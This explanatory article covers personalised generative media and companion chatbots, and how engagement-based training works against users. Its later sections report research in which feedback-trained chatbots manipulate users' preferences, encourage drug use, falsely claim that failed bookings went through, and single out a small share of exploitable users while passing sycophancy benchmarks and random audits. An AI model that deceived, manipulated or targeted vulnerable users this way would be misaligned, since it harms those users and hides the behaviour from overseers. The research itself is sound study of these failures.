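# Self-Regarding Harm from Personalised Generative Media That Only the User Sees

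## What are personalised generative media, and when is a harm only the user's own?

Personalised generative media are text, images, audio or video that an AI model produces to fit what a system has recorded or inferred about one user. Companion apps, which mainly offer a continuing relationship with an AI character, are the clearest example. A woman might open one in bed at ten o'clock after a late shift. The character, whose name and temperament she chose, asks about the job interview she mentioned the night before. She writes that it went badly. The reply is sympathetic but a little stiff, so she taps a button for another version, which she prefers. Later she asks for a story in which the two of them rent a house by the sea, and then for a picture of the house. An advertisement plays between chapters. She puts the phone down at half past twelve, though she had meant to stop at eleven.

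The evening is invented, but its details are common enough. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed Americans who use AI chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these users, 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality. One respondent, writing about lying down exhausted after work, called the chatbot "a comforting companion".

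Only the woman read the story, but the app stored which reply she rejected, how late she stayed, and whether she came back the next night. These reactions are private feedback, meaning feedback that comes only from the user.

### Choosing an item and making one

Search engines and streaming services were personalising their results long before generative AI. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) distinguishes recommenders, which choose from a fixed set of outputs, from generative systems, where personalisation changes the whole distribution of possible outputs.

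A recommender gives each item *i* in its catalogue a score *s*(*u*, *i*) for the user *u*, and shows the items that score highest. The catalogue may hold a hundred million videos, but each one existed before the user arrived and other people can find it. A generator draws an output *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*), where *x* is the user's latest request and *h* is the stored history of that user. Changing *h* makes every possible reply a little more or less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can in principle write 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different passages of 100 fragments, so the passage that one user reads may never occur again.

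The catalogue also limits how closely a recommender can fit a person, because the recommender cannot show a film that nobody has made. Generation loosens that limit for plots and pictures, and Cha notes that a system may also adopt different tones, assumptions and moral stances for different users.

Real products mix the two methods. 404 Media, in *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here*, describes social feeds filling with cheaply made AI posts on ever narrower subjects. Outside makers produce those posts and a recommender picks among them, so the content is generative but the personalisation is the older kind. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, intends to go further. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that its apps would soon have an AI able to "generate great personalized content for you". In July,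 in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he described a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" that would join posts from friends and creators. Both remarks are about the future, and in 2026 the fully generated personal feed is still mostly a plan. Most people encounter media made for them alone in conversations with AI.

### The products and their users

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the companion, which keeps one character and one relationship across sessions, with the general assistant, which just answers a question. Character.AI has the best public figures of any companion app because its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026) and its chief executive, Colin Adams, then described the business under oath. Adams declared that about 12 million people use the app each month and that active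 users average about 120 minutes a day (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). He added that usage varies widely, so a minority of heavy users may account for much of that average. Rijo notes that the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats over several months from October 2025, and that it is unclear from the declaration whether the average predates the change. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid over $32 million for the platform, brand and models, and says the service will continue.

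General chatbots with memory, which save facts from earlier conversations and feed them back into later ones, are far bigger. ChatGPT, the largest, passed a billion weekly users within four years of its launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Most of what its users do is unrelated to companionship, but most AI companionship seems to happen on general chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults about their AI use before a month-long experiment. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of the social and emotional users, and purpose-built companions for 5%. In the Elon survey, 83% of the social and emotional users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

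Estimates of how many such users there are depend heavily on the survey question. The results of two further American surveys, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), look incompatible at first.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven social, emotional or personal purposes in six months, including amusement | 27% |
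| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, May 2026 | Ever having used an "AI companion app" | 35% (8% frequent users) |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using Character.AI | 3% (7% of those aged 18–29) |

Verasight's 35% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 3% unless many respondents counted general chatbots, or various smaller apps, as companions. The Elon figure is also broad, because it includes people who have only asked a chatbot for a joke, and only 9% of those included had used AI for romantic chat. The surveys suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of adults in both countries have at least tried this kind of use, and that only a few per cent use AI daily for company.

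AI-video feeds are the most prominent of the newer products and the least private. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) describes Vibes, which Meta introduced in September 2025, as a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips that people scroll, remix and share. Meta began testing it as a separate app in early 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI would close Sora, its short-lived rival app, and noted how much scarce computing power it used. Because other people can watch the same clips, neither feed fits the strict case of media that only the user sees.

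Private image and story generators fit the definition because they make a picture or a piece of fiction on request and return it to the person who asked. Most figures on their use are indirect. People had made more than 20 billion images with Meta's tools by the autumn of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. That is a count of images, though, and people presumably shared many of them. Meta also said the number of people generating media each day in its Meta AI app tripled during 2025. The categories overlap, since a general chatbot will also write a private story for anyone who asks.

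### The user, the provider and everyone else

The woman with the companion app is the user. The company that runs the app is the provider, a second party with its own interests. Everyone else is a third party, including her family, a researcher, a regulator, and a stranger whose face appears in a picture. People often overlook the provider when they speak of a private chat as if it had one participant.

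Providers track engagement, meaning measured use such as minutes, messages, clicks or return visits. To find out what raises it, they run A/B tests, in which they split users at random, give each group a different version of the product, and compare the results. They can also train the model itself to increase engagement. Engineers first train a reward model to predict how highly people will rate an output, or how much use it will produce. They then use the reward model to steer another model, usually through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds that score well.

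Companies have a commercial motive to keep users engaged. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that revenue depends on delivering engaging experiences and on making money from that engagement, and that personalised replies from Meta AI had raised engagement in early tests. At Character.AI, advertising brought in about $2.5 million of the $5.3 million the company earned in August 2026, and the more time users spent in the app, the more advertisements it could show them.

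A provider does not always profit from another hour of use, because it has to pay for the computing power behind each reply. Character.AI's August revenue works out at about 44 cents per monthly user, computing made up 45% of its costs, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and seldom chats may be worth more to the provider than a devoted user who pays nothing. The provider's interests are distinct from the user's and coincide with them only some of the time.

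### How private is private?

Third-party oversight is scrutiny of outputs by someone who is neither the user nor the provider. A public video feed gets a lot of it, because any viewer can complain. A chat on a provider's servers normally gets none during the conversation. But the provider can usually read or scan the transcript, and outsiders may obtain it later through a court order, a leak or a sale.

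Character.AI's bankruptcy showed how that can happen. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that a bidder wanted the app's data, including users' accounts and extensive chat logs, and that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. The attorneys general said that more than 21 million American accounts had sensitive chat histories, and that 2.1 million of these belonged to minors. Many users seem to suspect that their chats are not private. In the Elon survey, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations were private.

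In some products, the provider can't see the output either. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta launched an incognito mode for its assistant on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app, for conversations that Zuckerberg said "even Meta can't see". Meta still designs the assistant and decides how it behaves, but it can't see what the assistant produces for a particular person.

In the most private case, a user downloads a model and runs it offline on a laptop or phone. No company then holds a transcript that a regulator could demand. Outsiders can still examine the model, often more freely than one that runs on a company's servers, but they cannot see what it wrote for a particular user. A provider that cannot see the chats also loses most of the private feedback it would otherwise train on. Local software can still store the user's history and adapt to it, so personalisation can continue without the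 company's involvement.

### When the harm is the user's own

Self-regarding harm is harm that falls directly on the person whose own choices expose them to it. John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty rests on a similar distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others. The word "directly" matters because nearly anything that hurts one person also hurts someone else indirectly.

Self-regarding harm is a wider idea than what Cha calls experiential harms, which users can identify and report as having felt bad. It also includes cases where a person is worse off without noticing, or notices but blames something else. It is narrower in another respect, because it assumes that the person's choices count as their own, which is reasonable for most adults but not for a twelve-year-old.

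Lost sleep is a clear case of harm that is only the user's own. The woman with the companion app stays up ninety minutes longer than she intended and is tired at work. Her colleagues may have a slower day, but this affects them only through her tiredness, and the direct loss is hers. The provider's design may well have helped to keep her awake, which affects who should be held responsible for the loss but not who suffers it. Losing sleep also doesn't prove that the evening harmed her on balance. In the Elon survey, 77% said that they often or sometimes feel better after talking with an AI, while 16% said that they often or sometimes feel worse, and she might think the comfort worth a tired morning.

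A sexual deepfake of a real person harms someone other than the user, even if only the user sees it. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody. The harm falls on the colleague, whose likeness he used without her consent. She doesn't have to know about the picture to be harmed by it. Few people would deny that a hidden camera harms the person it films, even if she never finds out and only its owner watches the footage. The picture could also leak. The fact that only the user sees an output is therefore no evidence that its harm is self-regarding.

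People disagree about whether neglecting one's family is a self-regarding harm. Suppose a father spends two hours each evening with a companion app instead of with his children, as he used to. On one view, this clearly harms others, because the children lose something they need and did not choose to lose it. On another view, the app is irrelevant, because what wrongs the children is his breach of duty, and he could neglect them just as thoroughly for work or golf. Counting the harms separately eases much of the dispute. His own loss of sleep or friendships is self-regarding, but the children's loss is not, because they have a claim on his time that a stranger lacks.

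For people with a weaker claim, such as an adult brother who misses the user's company, the answer depends on what adults owe one another, which no study of chatbots can settle. The provider's conduct can matter too. In the Elon survey, 6% said that their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with other people. Where that happens, the golf comparison no longer holds, because a golf course does not discourage players from spending time with others.

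## How does a system learn from one user's reactions?

When the woman with the companion app rejected a stiff reply and asked for another, the app could learn from her reaction. It learns in a loop. It records a reaction, infers what she likes, produces something that fits the inference, and records how she reacts to that. In the notation used earlier, the app draws a reply *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*), then adds both the reply and her reaction to the history *h*, which shapes what it produces next.

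Inferring an interest is the uncertain step, because a user who taps for another reply doesn't say why. She may have disliked the tone, or just wondered what else the character might say. Suppose the app starts with even odds that she prefers warm replies to plain ones, and that in other users' records, people who prefer warmth reject a stiff reply 40% of the time and everyone else rejects it 10% of the time. After she rejects one stiff reply, the probability that she prefers warmth is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 80%. After she rejects a second, it is 94%. Commercial systems usually leave this step to a neural network, but they too need data from thousands of other people to infer much from two taps.

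The app also stops collecting reactions to plain replies once it sends her only warm ones. If the guess was wrong, or if she wants something different next month, the data may never show it. Designers can correct for this by occasionally showing a reply that the system rates lower, though this will sometimes annoy the user.

A product can use a user's reactions in any or all of four ways: to change the text a model reads before it replies, to choose among several candidate replies, to train the model, and to predict what will interest the user, which guides how it creates new media.

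### Memory in the model's context

A language model's context is all the text it receives along with the user's latest message, including any saved notes. The notes on the woman might record that she had a job interview on Tuesday, prefers informal replies and likes stories set by the sea. These notes change the model's reply by changing its input. They don't change its parameters, the billions of numbers fixed by training. If she deletes the notes, they stop affecting later conversations.

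A new note in the system's memory can affect the very next reply, and nobody else's data has to change. But the note does not set a goal, so how the model uses it depends on training. A model trained to prolong conversations might treat the interview as a reason to ask one more question at midnight, while a model trained differently might use the same note to suggest that she get some sleep. That training usually draws on other people's reactions as well as hers.

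### Choosing among candidate replies

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters cast as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published an early account of ranking replies by user behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small by today's standards. The researchers trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, a separate reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one.

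The score was the estimated probability that a reply was "engaging", given the conversation so far. The researchers took most of their labels from users' behaviour. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages. With *K* = 2, a conversation with ten replies supplies eight engaging ones and two failures. Another rule counted any reply as a success unless the user asked for a replacement, as the woman did. Such labels are easy to collect, and the team could draw on 50 million partial conversations, but the labels are crude, because a user who left when her bus arrived produced the same label as one who left out of boredom.

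In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Retention is the share of users still using the chatbot a given number of days after their first conversation. Both figures are relative, so a 30% rise in day-30 retention could mean 13 active users in 100 instead of 10. The two figures also come from different tests. One month-long experiment compared the chatbot without a reward model to the same chatbot with each of three reward models, which were trained to predict different things.

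| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. Session length and retention are therefore separate measures of engagement, and a company that trains for long sessions will end up with a different product from one that trains for return visits.

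Users also rated some replies from one to four stars, which is closer to asking them what they thought. These ratings were less useful than behavioural data for lengthening conversations. About 84% of them were four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%. With behavioural data, each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which gives a company with many users a good reason to keep their chats.

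### Training the model on reactions

Ranking leaves the chatbot unchanged, so the app has to write and score extra replies for every message. Reinforcement learning instead builds the preference into the model's parameters. Meta tried this with "love" reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can add to the chatbot's replies by pressing and holding them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a live test.

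Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up ratings. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot that day, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot that gets more hearts makes people return, since people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

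The team trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. For each prompt, Llama wrote four replies, the reward model picked the best, and training made similar replies more probable. A penalty limited how far Llama could drift from its starting point. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

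Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The aggressive version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, a rise from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The moderate version received 9.7% more, but this gain is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the calculation treated every prompt as independent although one person can send many. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

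The trained versions were more cheerful, but they also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the aggressive version. In one conversation, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues attribute the frequent goodbyes to the data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned that association, and reinforcement learning then made the chatbot say goodbye more often.

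Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A chatbot that ends conversations sooner might be better for a user who wants to be asleep by eleven, but nobody designed it for her benefit. Chai's reward for continued conversation would have had the opposite effect, so the result depends on which user reaction the company chooses to count.

Other side effects were worse than the goodbyes. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The reward model tended to give low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Training on user feedback can also teach a model to manipulate people. To prevent the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, so that popular but useless replies aren't rewarded.

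### Generating media from predicted interests

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses a similar constraint in a system that makes video advertisements. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company joined its recommender to a video generator.

An encoder first turns every existing video into a short series of codes, some for its content and others for its style. A recommendation model reads a user's profile and past behaviour, including views, clicks, watch time and purchases, and predicts the codes of videos the user will respond to. An ordinary recommender would then look for the closest match in its catalogue. Kuaishou's system can instead pass the codes to a language model, which writes a shot-by-shot script that includes details of the product on sale. AI agents then plan the pictures, add speech and music, and finish the clip with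 subtitles and effects. The published example starts from the profile of a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care, household goods and bargains.

Clicks and purchases flow back into training through a reward with three parts:

*R* = *F* − *λ*₁ · max(0, *τ*₁ − *Q*) − *λ*₂ · max(0, *τ*₂ − *A*)

Here *F* is user feedback, *Q* measures the clip's quality, and *A* measures how well the clip matches the predicted interests. Each *τ* is a threshold, and each *λ* sets how heavily the system penalises a clip for falling below it. During training, the system adjusts each *λ* according to how far clips miss the threshold.

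In this invented example, *τ* = 0.7 and *λ* = 2 for quality, and two clips both match the user's interests well enough to avoid the other penalty. A clip with feedback of 0.9 and quality of 0.5 is 0.2 below the threshold, so it scores 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. A clip with feedback of 0.7 and quality of 0.8 is above the threshold, so it scores the full 0.7. The better-made clip scores higher even though users responded to it less. If the company raised the more popular clip's quality to 0.7, that clip would score 0.9 and rank first. Raising its quality further would not change its score, because only feedback counts above the threshold.

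The feedback term combines recorded actions, such as clicks, likes, saves and purchases, with forecasts of engagement from Kuaishou's ranking models. The company needs the forecasts because real reactions are sparse and slow to arrive. No term records the user's later judgement. If a mother buys a baby carrier after watching a clip and regrets it a week later, the clip still gets credit for the sale. The quality score doesn't measure her regret either, since it covers how the clip looks and sounds and how well the effects fit.

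In live A/B tests the full system earned up to 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong baseline, which already used a generative model to choose among existing videos. The platform has more than 400 million daily users in total, which is not the number in the test. About half of the gain came from improving the codes, which raised revenue by 0.9% without any new videos, although Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to personalised video generation. The generated clips and the training around them account for roughly the remaining 1%. That is a lot of money for a large advertising business, but it is a modest effect on behaviour, and revenue doesn't measure whether people enjoyed the clips or watched for longer.

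Kuaishou makes clips in advance because producing a video takes about three minutes, while predicting a user's interests takes about a tenth of a second. It stores the clips by interest code. When someone opens the app, the system looks for a clip with matching codes. If it finds none, it shows the nearest available clip and queues the missing one. Even this system does not make a separate video for each viewer, so two people with the same predicted interests can get the same one.

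### How much of the learning is about one person?

Chai, Meta and Kuaishou optimise mostly on pooled data. Each company trains its reward models on the behaviour of many users and then applies them to everyone. Outputs differ between users mainly because the shared models receive different inputs, such as each user's conversation or viewing history.

One person leaves too few hearts to train a reward model like Meta's. At Meta's average rate, a person who receives 50 replies a day leaves one heart every 20 days. Collecting the 100,000 hearts in the reward model's training data from that person alone would take more than 5,000 years. Training also takes more computing than any company would devote to a single user, since one round of Meta's reinforcement learning occupied 256 high-end chips for one to two days.

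Smaller models make individual learning more practical. In *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025) built REBECA, a research system that generates images from one person's past ratings, without a written prompt. They used a public set of about 41,000 photographs that 210 people had rated for beauty, and kept only raters who had liked at least 100 of them. All the raters share one model, which learns a small code for each person. Given that code and an instruction to produce something the person would like, the model generates a compressed description of an image, which a standard image generator turns into a picture.

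REBECA also has a setting that exaggerates personal taste. At every step the system makes one prediction with the user's code and one without it, and combines them as follows:

combined = generic + (1 + *ω*) × (personal − generic)

The researchers set *ω* to 10, so the system multiplies the difference between this user and the generic case by 11. A higher *ω* ties the images more closely to the user and makes them less varied. In the tests, predicted liking rose until *ω* reached about 10 and then levelled off.

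The raters never saw the new images, so those likings are predictions. Patron and colleagues trained another model to predict what each rater would like, and compared its scores for correctly matched images with its scores after shuffling the images among raters. The correct matches scored almost six standard deviations higher. This is strong evidence that the images depend on the person, but only indirect evidence that the person would have liked them. A detailed generic prompt for a harmonious, realistic picture did about as well as the personal codes on subject matter, presumably because many people like the same animals and mountains, but the personal codes did better on style.

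| System | What comes from pooled data | What is specific to one user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with memory | The language model | Saved notes and earlier messages |
| Chai | The chatbot and the reward model | The recent conversation |
| Meta's "love" training | The chatbot and the reward model | The current conversation |
| Kuaishou | The models and the store of clips | A profile and record of behaviour, which yield the predicted codes |
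| REBECA | The image model | A code learned from that person's ratings |

Pooling reactions across users puts people with unusual tastes at a disadvantage. Meta's reward model learned from the small minority of replies that users gave a heart, so users who react often had more influence than those who seldom do. Someone who finds cheerful farewells irritating may get more of them because other people gave them hearts.

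Pooled training can still produce different output for different users. A single model can learn to joke with users whose messages resemble those of people who rewarded jokes, and to be gentle with others. Combined with a long private history, it can fit one person closely despite having learned hardly anything from that person alone. The reply the woman rejected can affect the next message she receives, through the context. Months later, it may also become one example among millions in a training run that changes the app for everybody.

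Training a private image generator on one's own ratings may also become practical at home, since each training run of REBECA took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### What has become of the AI-video feeds?

A feed that generated each video from one viewer's reactions would bring the whole loop to mass entertainment. Comparisons with "digital heroin" refer to this prospect. The consumer AI-video feeds launched in 2025 did not generate videos this way, and one of the two best known has closed.

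OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025, and according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product was no longer available from 26 April 2026. The app had once topped Apple's App Store chart, but Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* attributes the closure to falling downloads and enormous daily computing costs. Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) also gives computing as the reason, although its headline links the closure to the TikTok habit that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, developed while researching the app for Sora. The evidence points to cost and weak demand rather than worry about compulsive scrolling. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the app may return.

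Meta instead expanded Vibes by testing it as a separate app, starting in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today. Meta justified the test by citing strong early traction inside its Meta AI app. It is unclear how far the standalone version has spread since then.

Vibes also depends on people, because its clips come from text prompts, as eWeek notes. A viewer's reactions can help decide which clip appears next, as on any social feed, but somebody else asked for that clip to be made. In Kuaishou's system, by contrast, predicted interest helps decide what gets made.

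That step probably came first in advertising largely because of cost, since a successful ad view can pay for the computing behind it. An entertainment feed would need a new clip every few seconds for each viewer, but a system like Kuaishou's takes three minutes to produce one, so it would fall behind almost immediately. Text is far cheaper to generate. A chatbot can write a reply for one person within seconds, read that person's response, and use it to write the next reply, so the complete loop already runs in ordinary private chats.

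## Why can a system that pleases its user work against that user?

A chatbot that learns from a user's reactions produces more of what she reacts well to, and most of the time this probably helps her. It can also leave her worse off, even if the provider means well. Her reactions may come from an impulse she would disown the next morning. The chatbot may gradually change her tastes until she approves of whatever it writes. Training on millions of people may also produce a chatbot that gives sound advice to most of them but bad advice to the few who respond well to bad advice.

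### Impulse and judgement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest to explain how online platforms misread people. The guest finishes a bowl of potato chips while wishing that somebody would take it away. A host who refills the empty bowl has mistaken the guest's behaviour for a preference, and makes matters worse. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

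Their mathematical model assumes a platform that wants only to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misreading them and none from greed. A user views one item after another. Each item is worth *v* on average to her considered judgement, and takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that she still has a use for more. Once she doesn't, further items are worth nothing to her and she would like to leave. But each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to her impulsive side, which moves on to the next item before she can decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. On average:

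items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The terms containing *q* describe the part of the session that she wanted, and the terms containing *p* describe the overrun.

Engagement can mislead a platform even without impulse. Set *p* to 0 and suppose the time the user spends on each item would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. Feed A's items are worth 3 each and she stops after each one with a chance of 0.5, so she views 2 on average and gains 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Feed B's items are worth 1.2 each and she stops after each one with a chance of 0.1, so she views 10 on average and gains 10 × (1.2 − 1) = 2. A platform that compares session lengths will choose B because she stays five times as long, even though she gains half as much. In the same way, a long series of instructional videos can get more engagement than one short, clear video that would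 help the user more.

If B's items were worth only 0.8, she would end at 10 × (0.8 − 1) = −2, and her session would look the same to the platform. This loss can't occur in the model, because the user correctly predicts the value of an average visit and stays away if it is negative. A real user ends at −2 only if she misjudges the feed when she opens it. That may be an easy mistake when the feed keeps adapting, because past visits are a poor guide to the next one.

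Adding impulse to Feed A makes the conflict sharper:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest at 0.8, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions always leave the user with no gain when only moreishness varies. Engagement climbs with each adjustment until people abruptly quit, and the platform cannot tell from session length that this is about to happen.

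Moreishness isn't always bad. If the more tempting items are also better, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. If no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. So whether maximising engagement benefits users depends a good deal on what the product serves, and a platform can't learn that from engagement alone. It can ask people how long they meant to stay, or suggest a break and see how many leave, since a user who still wants more will carry on. The woman with the companion app, who stayed up later than she intended, would probably have left at the first suggestion.

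The model is theoretical and uses no data from real users. It also treats items as independent draws from a fixed supply, whereas a chatbot writes each reply in response to the last message. This difference probably makes the problem worse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast supply of content to a host who can bioengineer chips, and the comparison is even closer for a system that generates its own content.

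### Changing the standard of judgement

The party guest wants the same things all evening, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose wants change. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and be sincerely pleased with the assistant.

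To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step to collect reward. At each step *t*, the person is in a cognitive state *θ*ₜ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines which reward function *R* scores the system's action. The action can also change the person's next state, and with it the standard by which the person judges later actions.

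In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, so he scores the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into one, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. Three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and Carroll and colleagues show that over three or more steps, the system collects the most reward by always exposing him. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have this kind of objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, including wants the recommender helped create. Chai's reward for continued conversation looks similar.

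Choosing more carefully which preferences the system should satisfy could help, but all eight ways of choosing that Carroll and colleagues compare have drawbacks.

| Objective | Whose verdict counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing, so influence pays even more |
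| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on improving that development, and some unwanted influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
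| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and influence away from that version can still pay |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

Optimising for initial reward can still harm the user, although it looks like the safest of these objectives because the system can't improve its score by changing the user's preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to loathe it, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still serves the ambition he started with.

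According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary training on human ratings is closest to final reward. People rate a reply after reading it, by which time it may already have flattered or persuaded them. On this view, sycophancy is a mild form of what happened to Bob.

One objection is that good teachers and therapists change people's preferences too. A man who hates exercise may be grateful a year later to the coach who ignored his complaints, and the numbers in Bob's example would fit him just as well. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the mathematics alone can't separate welcome influence from manipulation. Philosophers have tried to draw that line by asking what a person would want on reflection. The examples Carroll and colleagues use have only a few states and invented scores. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often a real companion app changes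 what its users want.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A chatbot can get high ratings without changing anybody if it finds the people who already rate bad advice highly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would produce such a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

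The researchers built four settings from 128,000 opening situations. In therapy conversations, users longed to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and users who couldn't see the failure gave poor ratings to a chatbot that admitted it. In the third setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, they had a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. In the fourth, users asked political questions and liked the chatbot to agree with them.

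Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some conversations with undecided users. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft and told users that failed bookings had gone through. It also stopped mentioning the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with political views no matter how extreme they were.

In real therapy conversations, many people would reward a hard truth over encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only some users open to exploitation. The chatbot read background notes that described these users as gullible or too dependent on it, and everyone else as independent. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the notes didn't call anyone gullible, so other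 consistent differences between the groups were enough for the chatbot to treat them differently.

Average scores are bad at detecting this. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users looked no different from the original. Reading conversations at random may not help much either. If the chatbot misbehaved in every conversation with the 2% and in no others, a tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

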